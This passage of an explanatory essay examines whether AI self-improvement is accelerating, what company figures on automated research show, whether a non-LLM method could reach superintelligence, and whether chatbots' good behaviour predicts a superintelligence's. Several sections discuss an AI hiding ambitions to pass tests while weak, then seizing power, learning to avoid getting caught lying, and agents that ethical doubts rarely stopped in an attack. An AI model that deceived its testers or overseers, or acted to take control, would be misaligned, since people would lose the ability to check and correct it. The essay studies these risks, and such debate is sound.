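*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) reduces the comparison to one number, similar to the reproduction number of an epidemic. If it is above 1, the effects of an improvement grow from one generation of AI to the next, and if it is below 1, they shrink. A system can pass 1 without anyone noticing an acceleration at first, because the early effects are small. Progress can also be fast while the number is below 1, for example because companies keep buying chips. The steady rise of the Epoch Capabilities Index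 (ECI) since 2024 therefore doesn't show whether AI self-improvement has started to sustain itself.

### Ideas without experiments

An AI that thinks of many new training methods still needs chips to test which ones work. Cunningham and colleagues report an estimate by Josh You of Epoch AI that about 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments, and 10% to the final training of its products.

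Suppose research output is proportional to the square root of thinking multiplied by experiments. If the number of experiments stays fixed, doubling the thinking raises output by only 41%, so k falls from 1 to 0.5. With b at 0.8, each doubling of ability would then take 1.23 times as long as the last, and the explosion in the table's first column would become a slowdown. If every new idea needed a fixed amount of computation, k would fall to zero once the chips were fully used.

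AI researchers could partly overcome this constraint. More efficient algorithms let the same chips run more experiments, and a better researcher wastes fewer of them on bad ideas. But some improvements only help in very large models, so small experiments may miss them. Cunningham and colleagues work through an extreme case in which better algorithms stop raising ability until the company has more computing power for training. The one study they cite on how far researchers' work can replace experiments was inconclusive.

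OpenAI calls computing power a "gating factor" for progress, and events in August 2026 provide a little evidence for this. On 7 August, OpenAI tightened security around GPT-6 Astra, and over the next week the chips allocated to reinforcement learning on models of that class fell by 59.2%. Work on other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity. OpenAI's researchers evidently had other experiments ready to run, as one would expect if they lacked chips more than ideas. However, few companies would leave such expensive equipment idle in any case.

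### What the companies report

Anthropic and OpenAI publish the most detailed figures on automated research. Both companies sell the agents they measure and choose which figures to release.

Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February 2026. Anthropic uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI has no involvement, to AL5, where it works without people. "Leads" means AL4, where a person gives only a general instruction and supervises while AI does most of the task. AI had reached at least AL3, where it does large parts of a task under close direction, in more than 90% of the work, but it had not reached AL5 in any of it. Anthropic based the ratings on internal records such as Slack messages and acknowledges that its own models made them.

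The index measures how Anthropic does its research, not how fast the research goes. If the 26% were a share of working time, and Claude reduced that time to nothing, the research would go about 1.35 times as fast (1/(1 − 0.26)). Any further gain would have to come from speeding up the remaining 74%.

OpenAI announced in September that it had an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August its research staff were using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* notes that this figure measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

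The same post gives reasons not to read too much into the word "intern". Over the previous six months, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. High-level planning made up a tiny share of what the agents wrote, and people still decided what to pursue. OpenAI's researchers were running more experiments than ever, but they also had many more chips.

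An Anthropic study from October suggests that human attention has become scarce too. Its agents' combined working hours passed those of its employees in March, and by August the agents that employees directed were working six times as many hours as the employees. But Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that agents spent around 80% of their session time waiting for human input. Setting up and supervising AI took up 22% of interactive sessions in spring 2026, up from 10% the previous autumn. In some teams, reading everything Claude produced in these sessions could take more than half the working week, according to the Russian technology site ixbt's *Anthropic сократила джуниор-специалистов среди технических сотрудников с 27% до 9%* (2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that code review has also become a bottleneck at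 Anthropic. A company could remove this limit by letting agents approve one another's work, but it would then lose its main check on what they were doing.

### Easy gains and hard ones

Some of the companies' most impressive results come from tasks with plenty of room for improvement. On an Anthropic test that asks a model to speed up training code, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster by April 2026. Tom's Hardware reports that a skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. For another comparison, Anthropic chose 129 cases in which a human's choice of next step in a research project left room for improvement, and the model's proposed step was better 64% of the time. Anthropic also did not separate the progress due to AI's help from the progress due to more chips, more data and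 human research.

METR tested six AI models on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The easy gains were gone, as contributors had already made training 33 times faster in 82 steps. METR estimated, very roughly, that each further 1% improvement had taken contributors 16 hours of work, much of it on ideas that failed. The AI models started from a highly optimised version, with up to $10,000 to spend, and made only small contributions, according to The Decoder.

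*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such an agent to a robot that helps pick apples. Several observers think agents are picking only the low-hanging fruit. If so, a large early gain is little guide to the next one, because the agent may have already found the easy improvements. What agents can reach may also change with each new model. The start-up Prime Intellect has since reported agents beating the human baseline in a large automated search on the NanoGPT task.

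Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that benchmark scores may not reflect how much of a company's research is done by AI. They propose tracking measures such as the share of research spending that goes to capital rather than labour. A company that trusted AI to do research would presumably spend less on salaries and more on chips.

### Two rejected papers

An agent optimising code has a score to improve, but much of research consists of deciding what is worth measuring. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on this kind of work, using the questions behind two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agents couldn't look up the answers.

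The main agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, chips for experiments and access to the web. Each had to produce a paper good enough for a top conference. The researchers who wrote the original papers graded the results as conference reviewers would. They gave one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents did all the engineering without human help and proposed directions close to those of the original researchers. They then tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as findings. Both agents abandoned their most ambitious targets within ten hours and never fundamentally changed their approach after that. They also requested comments from AI reviewers, which never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds. The AI reviews covered many of the problems that the human graders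 later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

The original researchers had spent months on their questions, so a human team given six days might have failed too. But both agents used less than half their model budget and stopped hours before the deadline, even though their papers fell short of their own standard. This looks more like poor judgement than a shortage of time, and it fits METR's finding that models couldn't design a useful new test of AI.

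The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kapoor and Narayanan, who both worked on the study, are well-known sceptics of rapid AI progress. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, and saw nearly all the same failures. But the study covered only two questions, and companies have released stronger models since. It is good evidence about what agents could do in mid-2026, but it doesn't show how their abilities are changing over time.

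Other AI-written papers have passed peer review, including one at a 2025 workshop and, according to its makers, one at a major language conference. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that this shows much. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same submissions, it found that a second review would have rejected about half the accepted papers. Developers can also submit many papers and report only the successes. If each weak paper had a 10% chance of acceptance, 20 submissions would have an 88% chance of producing at least one acceptance.

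### Is the loop strong enough?

Cunningham and colleagues used the available data to estimate whether the loop can sustain itself. In this loop, more capable AI makes researchers more productive, more research makes algorithms more efficient, and more efficient algorithms make the next model more capable. They measured capability with the ECI. The loop sustains itself if one extra point on the index eventually leads to at least one further point.

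Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year, so Cunningham and colleagues assume that 1% more effort eventually brings about 1% more efficiency. Epoch's data suggest that gaining one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) takes an efficiency gain of about 15%. Each new point must therefore raise research productivity by at least 15% for the improvement to sustain itself.

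To estimate the actual increase, they compared Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies hadn't clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. The newer model scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's engineers have since estimated that Claude makes them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09). At that rate, one extra point leads to only about 0.56 of another, so the first point and all the gains that follow from it total about 2.3 points.

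Even the 9% is probably too high, because it relies on employees' estimates of their own productivity. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, an outside assessment of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, warns that such surveys rarely give well-calibrated answers. It also criticises Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that research speeds up substantially before AI does all of it.

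But the conclusion depends heavily on its inputs. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, not threefold. That figure would lower the threshold to between 7% and 8%, which a 9% return would exceed. If research effort were instead growing ninefold a year, the threshold would roughly double. OpenAI says the share of its research computing power devoted to internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months, so effort may well be growing faster than the calculation assumes.

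The return per point also seems to be rising. If one of the two doublings in that fourfold gain came in the last five of the 16 points, the recent return would be about 15% per point (2^(1/5) ≈ 1.15), right at the threshold. In a note on the paper, two of its co-authors at METR (2026) call the calculation "very loose" and say they cannot rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration". Their result is best read as a rough estimate that the loop was too weak as of mid-2026, and it is little guide to 2028.

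Ramez Naam, who criticized METR's graph, also thinks the loop is too weak to sustain itself. He found that OpenAI's 80% time horizon had recently grown slowly. That is what we would expect if automated research had not yet made much difference, but the slow growth covers only a few months.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic sounds much less doubtful. In a September essay, he wrote that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". Shirin Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that the essay called for government regulation and a broader slowdown. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had also asked companies to slow down voluntarily.

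The disagreement is partly about what "recursive self-improvement" means. METR notes that some people use the term for any feedback from AI to its own development, while others reserve it for growth that keeps accelerating or needs no humans. Amodei is clearly right in the first, broader sense, and Cunningham and colleagues agree that such feedback exists. But by the definition in *When AI builds itself*, from Amodei's own company, full recursive self-improvement had not begun.

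A September 2026 paper by more than 20 researchers, including Bengio and his fellow Turing Award winner Geoffrey Hinton, cites tentative extrapolations in which AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028, according to the Brazilian magazine Exame. That forecast is compatible with Cunningham's result, because AI could do all the research and still make slower progress each year if the difficulty of finding new ideas rose fast enough. But the forecast relies on trends in what agents can do, and agents have improved fastest on tasks where a program can check their work.

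### Faster progress at what?

A self-sustaining loop might improve only some abilities. Cunningham and colleagues think the narrow abilities that help AI to optimise algorithms are more likely to accelerate first than the broad ones that matter in the rest of the economy. AI might then solve old problems in mathematics but make slow progress in messier fields, leaving it well short of superintelligence.

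Even within AI research, the gains from improving one part can run out. Suppose half the cost of training comes from a process that AI can improve and half from one that it can't. Making the first process free would only halve the total cost. Similarly, if a program already uses half of its chips' computing capacity, a perfect rewrite can only double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to produce growth spurts that start quickly and then stall until AI can improve the next part.

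A narrow system could escape this pattern by discovering something of broad use. One proposed example is an algorithm that learns from far fewer examples and lets a model update its parameters while it works, giving it the continual learning that today's agents lack. But finding such an algorithm would probably require dropping a failing approach and trying another, which the agents in Kirgis's study did badly. Human researchers might also find it first. Steven Byrnes thinks a new method of this kind could produce a sudden jump in ability without any self-improvement.

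## If another method is needed, is superintelligence far away?

On the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Soares and Yudkowsky answer the question *Could LLMs advance all the way to superintelligence?* with "It isn't clear". They note that researchers have already overcome some old limits, such as LLMs' inability to follow a long chain of reasoning. They say they wrote the book to warn about superintelligence, not LLMs in particular. They discuss LLMs because LLMs are the approach that currently works, and because they show how little anyone understands about the minds that companies are growing.

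The claim that LLMs won't lead to superintelligence doesn't answer the warning about its dangers. Steven Byrnes has argued since 2023 that people confuse doubt about LLMs with doubt about the danger. He doubts that LLMs will transform the world, yet he puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at about 90%. In *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective* (2023), he gives the example of Sarah Constantin's essay "Why I am not an AI doomer". Constantin agreed that AGI is possible, that by default it would kill everyone, and that making it value human life is difficult or perhaps impossible. She disagreed only with the claim that scaling LLMs would produce it soon. Byrnes thought she should have picked another title. Venkatesh Rao argued that a powerful agent would need a robot body. Byrnes replied that, if so, people would sooner or later build one with a body.

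The need for another method is reassuring only if researchers are unlikely to find it soon or the resulting AI would be easier to control, and Byrnes doubts both.

### The brain as proof of a better method

Byrnes would count an AI as AGI only if it could write a business plan, found a company and build it up to $1 billion a year in revenue with no human help. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he predicts that LLMs will never do this, whatever companies add to them. But some algorithm can, because people do it.

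Byrnes's main evidence is the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. He describes it as more or less a single learning algorithm, repeated across about 100 million similar units. The algorithm starts out random and learns from experience. Evolution shaped the cortex for life on the African savannah, yet people with the same brain design went on to invent farming, computers and rockets. Someone operating a new kind of remote-controlled robot gets better at it within hours, without any redesign of the brain. Byrnes thinks an AI with an equivalent algorithm would learn new jobs in the same way, without the specialised data and exercises that companies now prepare for LLMs.

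He concludes that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that LLMs lack. He adds that the whole design has to fit in the genome. Human DNA holds less than a gigabyte of information, while the parameters of a 70-billion-parameter model take up about 140 gigabytes. Genes therefore can't hold nearly as much knowledge as a trained network, and must mostly specify how to acquire it.

But a gigabyte is a loose limit, since the code that trains an LLM is far shorter. A critic who replied to the post at length thinks the brain is much more complex than an LLM. The cortex proves that some method can do things today's AI can't, but not that the method is simple or that a small team could find it.

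Byrnes also expects the new method to need very little computing power. He guesses that one gaming graphics card could run a human-level AI at human speed, and could also train it from scratch, though slowly. In practice, he expects researchers to use about ten of Nvidia's H100 chips and finish training in a couple of weeks. Ten chips, each doing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, would do about 5 × 10^21 operations in two weeks. Epoch AI's figure for training GPT-4 is 2 × 10^25, about 4,000 times as many.

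If he is right, tens of thousands of groups could train a superintelligence, and governments couldn't prevent this by watching the big data centres. But the estimate rests largely on his opinions about what the brain computes, and he also says nobody knows how the cortex works. Scientists can count neurons and connections without understanding them, but the count is only a rough guide to what a computer would need.

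### From unimpressive to superintelligent

Byrnes thinks it might take only 0 to 30 person-years of research to get from the first impressive version of the new method to superintelligence. His upper limit for the time this would take is two years, long enough for fifteen researchers to do 30 person-years of work. He doesn't rule out getting there in a single training run. By his account, the *AI 2027* scenario allows millions of person-years for the same progress.

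Byrnes's estimate is so low because he thinks most of the work comes earlier. LLMs became useful quickly by absorbing what people had written, but he believes this also limits them to roughly what people know. A brain-like system would have to work things out for itself, as AlphaZero did in chess and Go. Deaf children in Nicaragua created a grammatical language without having one to copy, which nobody expects a network trained without any language to do. A system that could reach human level this way could, in his view, keep improving with little extra research. Its developers could enlarge it, speed it up and let copies share what they had learned.

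On this account, the world would get almost no warning, because the new method would look like a minor research topic until shortly before it produced a superintelligence. A weaker version might never go on sale.

The critic expects weaker versions to come first. To match top experts, an early version might need 1,000 times as much computation as a human lifetime of learning. Somebody would run it on a large cluster, where it could automate much of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. Developers could also combine the method with LLMs or train it on human text, which would make it useful sooner and at a lower level of ability. The critic estimates from AlphaZero's record that going from skilled human to strongly superhuman performance takes 30 to 300 times more computing power. A simple core also doesn't guarantee quick results. A 30-page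 guide could explain much of how modern LLMs work, but building them took many years of research.

Byrnes replies that progress would be slow only if some bottleneck let the method do impressive things but kept it short of superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of work, and he can't see what that bottleneck would be. He also expects that once researchers understand the brain in outline, they will quickly fill in whatever is missing by using the 100,000 or so existing papers on its details.

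The critic has the stronger argument. Chess programs, Go programs and LLMs all went through years of weak versions, and failing to think of a bottleneck is poor evidence that there isn't one. But even if Byrnes's estimate is far too low, the prospect isn't much more comfortable. If the work took 3,000 person-years instead of 30, and could be divided up, a company with 1,500 researchers could still finish it in two years.

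### Would someone have found it already?

AI companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year, and whoever found a far better method could make a fortune. If such a method existed, one might expect someone to be using it by now.

Byrnes concedes that very profitable technologies rarely arrive through sudden breakthroughs that could have come many years earlier. His few exceptions include wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin and a redesigned baseball bat that became popular in 2025. He also points to the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved mathematics problem with a $1 million prize. The lack of a solution so far doesn't show that no proof exists or that the proof must be long. The statistics of cause and effect confused researchers for decades before Judea Pearl and others found a simple framework.

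The suitcase is a weak example, because few people were trying to improve luggage. The Riemann hypothesis is a closer match, since able people have looked hard for a proof and failed. The cortex is a counterexample to the strong form of the objection, because it uses a learning method with abilities that today's AI lacks, and nobody has worked out that method despite decades of effort.

That same record also counts against an early date, because it isn't obvious why neuroscientists and AI researchers should succeed in the next decade or two after failing for decades. In June 2025 Byrnes estimated "probably 5 to 25 years", or about 2030 to 2050, and added that nobody knows. He supports the early end by pointing to how fast AI has changed. Deep learning, the training of networks with many layers, was still a neglected area in 2012, and the field went from having no LLMs in 2018 to GPT-4 in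 2023. These cases show that five years can be enough once researchers have a promising idea, but not how long it takes to find one.

Byrnes doesn't expect LLMs to find the new method on their own, though he thinks they will help with the research, as search engines and programming tools do.

### What Byrnes has revised

In June 2026 Byrnes added a note to his 2023 post saying that he regretted the word "plateau". Each version of the chess program Stockfish easily beats the last, he observed, but no chess program is going to take over the world. On a test that was half chess puzzles and half sports trivia, Stockfish would be stuck at 50% however much it improved at chess. He now says that LLMs may keep improving at many things but will always be bad at certain essential ones.

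Byrnes had already said much of this to Liron Shapira early in the year. When Shapira asked whether the long tasks that agents could now do had surprised him, Byrnes said he had never had a strong view, but supposed that if forced to guess beforehand, he would have been surprised. He hadn't yet tried the coding agents himself.

The revision makes his view more accurate but harder to test, because rising scores, which would have counted against a plateau, don't count against a permanent weakness in some other area. He says the weakness is in building new concepts on top of new concepts for centuries, as people do, with no outside source of answers. If someone put millions of LLMs in a sealed box with a virtual world to explore and opened it after thousands of years, he thinks they wouldn't have built up new sciences as humanity did.

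He gives two reasons. First, an LLM struggles with large amounts of complex new material that is in the text it is reading but not in its parameters. Second, training the model on its own ideas would put them into its parameters, but something would have to decide which ideas were worth keeping. He thinks the model's mistakes would compound if it kept whatever seemed right to it. The second reason is weakest in mathematics, where a program can check proofs, so a model needn't keep false results. It still needs some way to tell which true results are worth building on.

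Nobody can run the sealed-box experiment, but Byrnes suggested a smaller one to Shapira. Someone could spend a year inventing a complicated and unusual programming language, keep it off the internet, and see whether Claude Code could use it as well as its inventor. Byrnes guessed that Claude Code couldn't, but he wasn't certain.

### Imitation and ruthlessness

Byrnes expects the next kind of AI to be more dangerous than LLMs because of how it would get its abilities. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), he notes that an AI choosing actions at random would never found a successful company, and he thinks that in practice it could find the right actions in only two ways. It can imitate skilled people, or it can search for actions that will bring about a result it is aiming at. He calls the second approach consequentialism.

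An imitator copies human restraint along with human skill, because most of the people it learned from weren't ruthless, whereas a consequentialist has restraint only if its goal includes it. Byrnes says that consequentialist systems treat "it's good if the human is happy" as an order to make happiness as likely as possible, which might mean drugging the person by force. Similarly, a penalty for lying becomes a penalty for getting caught lying. People also pursue goals, but evolution gave them social instincts, and Byrnes is researching how those instincts work and whether an AI could have something similar.

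He argues that the danger depends little on which method succeeds. If LLMs go on relying on imitation, they won't get far beyond human knowledge, and someone will eventually build a consequentialist system that does. He expects this outcome, but if someone does push LLMs far beyond human knowledge, it will be by making them consequentialist.

Byrnes cites the experiments by Yue's group and by Karan and Du to support his claim that LLMs get nearly all their abilities from imitation. Those experiments used small models, and companies have greatly increased reinforcement learning since. In the Hugging Face attack, ethical doubts rarely stopped the agents, which suggests that imitation may already be losing some of its influence on how models behave.

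One reader objected that a perfect imitator of humans would also imitate how they invent things. Human inventors pursue results without being sociopaths, so an AI could perhaps learn both invention and restraint from them. Byrnes answered that LLMs copy what people know at a given moment, not how they learn. In his example, an LLM that read the diaries of 1,000 people who spent a month studying an advanced branch of mathematics would know the mathematics and the usual beginners' mistakes, but wouldn't gain a general ability to make sense of a new subject.

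This is a claim about what today's training achieves, and a company could test it by training a model on such records for many subjects and then trying it on a new one. The claim also leaves open a middle case, in which an AI starts from imitation and then learns from results while keeping some of the restraint it copied. Byrnes thinks the influence of the human text would eventually fade. But developers might need it to last only until such systems could help find something more permanent.

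### LeCun's world models

Yann LeCun, who has argued that errors accumulate in an LLM's output, agrees with Byrnes that LLMs are the wrong method but is much less worried about what might replace them. He left Meta in late 2025 and founded Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs (AMI) in Paris, with about $1 billion from its first investors. In *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, Dina (2026) reports LeCun's argument that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online.

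A rough calculation suggests that the amount of data isn't the main difference. By the age of four, a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the eyes send the brain 2 megabytes a second, they have sent about 1.2 × 10^14 bytes by then, or 30 trillion tokens of text at four bytes each. Much of what children see also repeats what they saw a moment before, and people born blind learn to reason perfectly well. LeCun's case is stronger if it is about what the learner predicts. Like Sutton, he wants AI to learn to predict what will happen rather than what a person would say.

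LeCun calls the part of an AI that does this a world model. Many companies now use the term, some for software that generates explorable 3D scenes. He means something that lets an agent "predict the consequences of its own actions", according to O'Brien (2026), in *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'*.

LeCun favours a design called a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. One network, the encoder E, turns a scene x into a shorter list of numbers. A second network, the predictor P, takes this list and a possible action a, and predicts the list for the next scene. Training reduces the squared distance between the prediction and the encoder's list for what actually happened:

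‖P(E(x now), a) − E(x next)‖²

Because the model predicts this summary rather than every pixel, it can learn that a glass knocked off a table will break without predicting where each splinter will land. The formula alone would allow the encoder to give every scene the same summary, which would make every prediction perfect but useless. Designers therefore add a condition that keeps the summaries different.

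To act, the system tries out sequences of actions in its world model and carries out the one whose predicted result best meets its goal. LeCun thinks this makes it controllable. VentureBeat's *Three ways AI is learning to understand the physical world* quotes him saying that people can give such systems goals and "by construction, the only thing they can do is accomplish those goals".

Engineers could write down this system's goal and inspect it, which is an advantage over an LLM, because training leaves an LLM with tendencies that nobody chose and that are hard to find among its parameters. But if a system can only accomplish its goals, nothing makes it take account of what they leave out, which is what Byrnes fears. A hospital scheduler told to shorten the average wait could do so by turning away the patients who take longest to treat. Its designers could forbid that, but they would have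 to anticipate it, along with every other harmful shortcut it might find. They would also have to turn an idea such as "harm" into something a computer can calculate, perhaps with another trained network that makes its own mistakes. Byrnes says in a separate critique that LeCun's plan has an unsolved alignment problem.

LeCun continues to play down the danger of AI in general. NDTV's *AI Godfather Calls Dario Amodei's Mindset 'Medieval', Questions OpenAI exit* (2026) reports that in November 2026 he accused Dario Amodei of "hyping the dangers" so that governments would ban models that anyone can download. Even if he is right about Amodei's motives, they have no bearing on whether LeCun's own designs would be safe.

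AMI had shown little in public by late 2026. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reported that research papers from LeCun's circle in May supported the approach but showed that current models "stay brittle". ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), an automated summary of a TechCrunch report, reported that in September Michael Rabbat, AMI's vice-president for world models, said the company was in a "research and building phase" and wouldn't discuss its product plans. AMI does have partners, though, including the healthcare company Nabla.

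Other groups have released more. In November a university in Abu Dhabi published PAN 2, a free world model that takes a scene and a written action and predicts what happens next as video. WAM's *MBZUAI launches open-source PAN 2 model to simulate physical events* (2026) explains that the model first predicts a change in an internal summary, then reconstructs the picture so that people can compare its predictions with real events. The university calls it a first step towards practical intelligence.

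None of these projects has shown that a world model can do the kind of intellectual work that LLM agents already do. This is some evidence that a replacement for LLMs isn't close. It wouldn't reassure Byrnes, though, because he expects the next method to look unimpressive until very late.

### Estimating the wait

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander (2026) accepts for the sake of argument that LLMs will never become AGI. He then estimates how long we should expect to wait for an advance as important as the transformer, the type of network behind today's LLMs, which researchers introduced in 2017. He makes this estimate without deciding what the new method will be.

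He uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb which says that something that has lasted t years will probably last about t more. The rule follows from assuming that we are at a random point in the gap between two advances. Let f be the fraction of the gap that has already passed, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. If t years have passed, the whole gap is t/f years long. The next advance comes within s years if t/f is at most t + s, which means that f must be at least t/(t + s). The probability of that is

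1 − t/(t + s) = s/(t + s)

With t = 9, the chance is 25% (3/12) within three years and 50% (9/18) within nine. Alexander points out that even someone who is sure that LLMs won't be enough should therefore give a new paradigm a 25% chance of arriving by about 2029. For an advance as large as deep learning, which he dates to 2010, the chance reaches 25% after about five years.

The answer depends mostly on the choice of t. The table applies the formula to the more recent advances on Alexander's list and to one of the oldest.

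| Most recent advance of the required size | Years since (t) | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | Chance within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning before answering (2024) | 2 | 8 months | 2 years | 83% |
| Chatbots trained on human ratings (2022) | 4 | 1.3 years | 4 years | 71% |
| Transformer (2017) | 9 | 3 years | 9 years | 53% |
| Deep learning (2010) | 16 | 5.3 years | 16 years | 38% |
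| Multi-layer networks (1967) | 59 | 20 years | 59 years | 14% |

LeCun thinks AGI could come from deep learning without LLMs, which fits the transformer row. Marcus wants to combine deep learning with something else, which might need an advance as large as deep learning itself. In 2023 Byrnes thought the most likely route didn't use deep networks. That would put his paradigm in the last row, where the chance is only about 30% within 25 years, so he needs a reason other than Lindy's law for his estimate of "probably 5 to 25 years".

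The list may be biased. The gap from multi-layer networks to deep learning was 43 years, and the gaps since then were seven, five and two years. Progress may have sped up, or small advances may look like landmarks while they are recent.

The assumed distribution matters less over short periods than over long ones. Suppose such advances instead arrive at random at a constant average rate of one every nine years. The chance of one arriving within s years is then 1 − e^(−s/9), which gives 28% within three years and 63% within nine. But the chance of waiting more than 50 years is under half a percent, compared with 15% under Lindy's law, which Alexander assumes.

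Alexander treats his estimate as an upper limit on the wait because the number of AI researchers has grown so fast. If discovery depends on total research effort rather than on years, and effort doubles every three years, the next 2.7 years will contain as much effort as the last nine. The 50% point would then come after 2.7 years instead of nine. This assumes that new ideas aren't getting harder to find and that the extra researchers are looking for a new paradigm, but most of them are improving LLMs.

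His conclusion also requires that one advance be enough, which Lindy's law can't establish because it only estimates when the next big idea may come. Soares and Yudkowsky allow that superintelligence might take one new algorithm or four. If advances come at a constant average rate of one every nine years, the chance of at least four within nine years is about 2%, compared with 63% for at least one.

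Alexander doesn't expect a long delay between finding the idea and using it. It took five years to get from the transformer to ChatGPT, but he says companies spent most of that time building up the computing power they now have. He also thinks companies have little reason to pursue a new paradigm while scaling still works. If it stopped working, he expects they would try the proposals they already had, and after a few months of confusion progress would resume where LLMs had left off.

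Events after GPT-4.5 partly support him, because companies already had reinforcement learning on checkable tasks to turn to. But they added it to LLMs, which kept everything they had learned from text. A method that replaced LLMs might not be ready when companies needed it. Byrnes also argues that it wouldn't continue the old trend, because it would start far below the best LLMs and might overtake them before it had produced enough results to plot on a graph.

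## Does the behaviour of chatbots show how a superintelligence would behave?

If a superintelligence came from a new method of the kind Byrnes expects, the good conduct of chatbots would be little evidence of how it would behave. Soares and Yudkowsky go further and argue that even a superintelligence developed directly from today's chatbots might not behave as they do. They reason that it would be the first system able to defeat humanity, and that nobody can safely find out in advance what an AI would do with that option.

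### Before and After

Their book divides the development of AI into two periods. In the first, an AI isn't powerful enough to kill everyone or capable enough to resist attempts to change its goals. In the second, it "must never try to kill us, because it would succeed". Alignment means getting an AI to pursue the goals its developers intend. They have to do this in the first period, and the result has to hold in the second. Engineers usually improve a design by building it, watching it fail and fixing the cause, but here they could do that only with the weaker systems.

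In *A Closer Look at Before and After* (If Anyone Builds It), Soares and Yudkowsky compare predicting a superintelligence's behaviour from that of chatbots to testing a co-worker called Bob before making him dictator of a country. The testers first make him mock dictator of a town, and he behaves well. But the townspeople can still beat him up and deny him the real job, so an ambitious Bob would behave well too. If an honest Bob would pass the trial 99% of the time and an ambitious one 95%, testers who began with even odds should still give a 49% chance that he is ambitious after he passes.

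Developers could try to convince a weak AI that it can take over, and train it not to. Soares and Yudkowsky object that an AI they can fool is not the AI that needs to be safe. Telling a system that it has a weapon is also different from letting it build one and understand it in detail. Reading the AI's mind would help only if researchers had a good theory of how its thoughts will change as it grows more capable, and they could test that theory only in the Before period, when failure is not yet fatal. Setting several superintelligences to police one another has the same drawback, because the arrangement would get its first real test when failure was fatal.

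The same page has a parable about physics. Aliens offer Earth great wealth for making a delivery to another star at close to the speed of light, but will destroy Earth if the delivery fails. Physicists who know only Newton's mechanics have a huge record of successful predictions and a few small anomalies, such as a slight drift in Mercury's orbit. They would want to go ahead, but would fail because Newton's laws don't hold at such speeds. To prevent this, a regulator would have had to refuse the delivery because of the anomaly in Mercury's orbit.

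The parable shows that a theory with an excellent record can still fail outside the range where people have tested it, but not how often this happens. Newton's laws also worked in many situations where nobody had yet tested them, including the first flights to other planets.

### Would the failures grow in plain sight?

In *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on alignment at OpenAI, argues that the book draws the line between the two periods much too sharply. He says that AI has improved continuously, though exponentially, and that different skills pass the human level at different times. He expects a long series of systems between one whose failure leaks private data and one whose failure kills everyone. In hacking, for instance, AI might match a top expert, then a top team, then the best-equipped state. At each stage,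 developers could see which alignment methods still worked, and defenders would have better AI too.

Barak rewrites the story of Bob accordingly. Many generations of Bobs would work as interns, then as junior and senior staff, then as managers of other Bobs, and perhaps as mayors and governors. For the final betrayal to come as a surprise, every one of them would have to hide his intentions perfectly while making mistakes at everything else. Each Bob would also have many copies. If each of 1,000 copies had an independent 1% chance of giving itself away, the chance that none did would be about 0.004%. The chances wouldn't really be independent, because the copies share the same parameters and would tend to make the same decision, but the copies would at least meet different circumstances.

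Barak expects many chances to get AI safety right before the consequences could end the world. He doesn't conclude that AI will be safe, and adds that "humanity is still perfectly capable of blowing all its shots". He disagrees with the book's claim that there is only one chance, and with the near-total ban on AI development that the book bases on that claim.

Yudkowsky replied in the comments that the gap is between a situation where people can observe failures and learn from them and one where "failure kills the observer". He added that "Continuous motion between those points does not change the need to generalize across them." Rob Bensinger, his colleague at MIRI, has compared this to giving a general one new soldier a day. The army never grows suddenly, but tests done while the general is too weak to stage a coup are a poor guide to what he will do once he can.

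Yudkowsky is right on this point, and Barak largely accepts it in practice. Barak describes alignment as a series of problems in which developers use what they learned from the first n to solve the next. As one commenter observed, he is conceding that methods must carry over from earlier problems to later ones, and arguing that they will.

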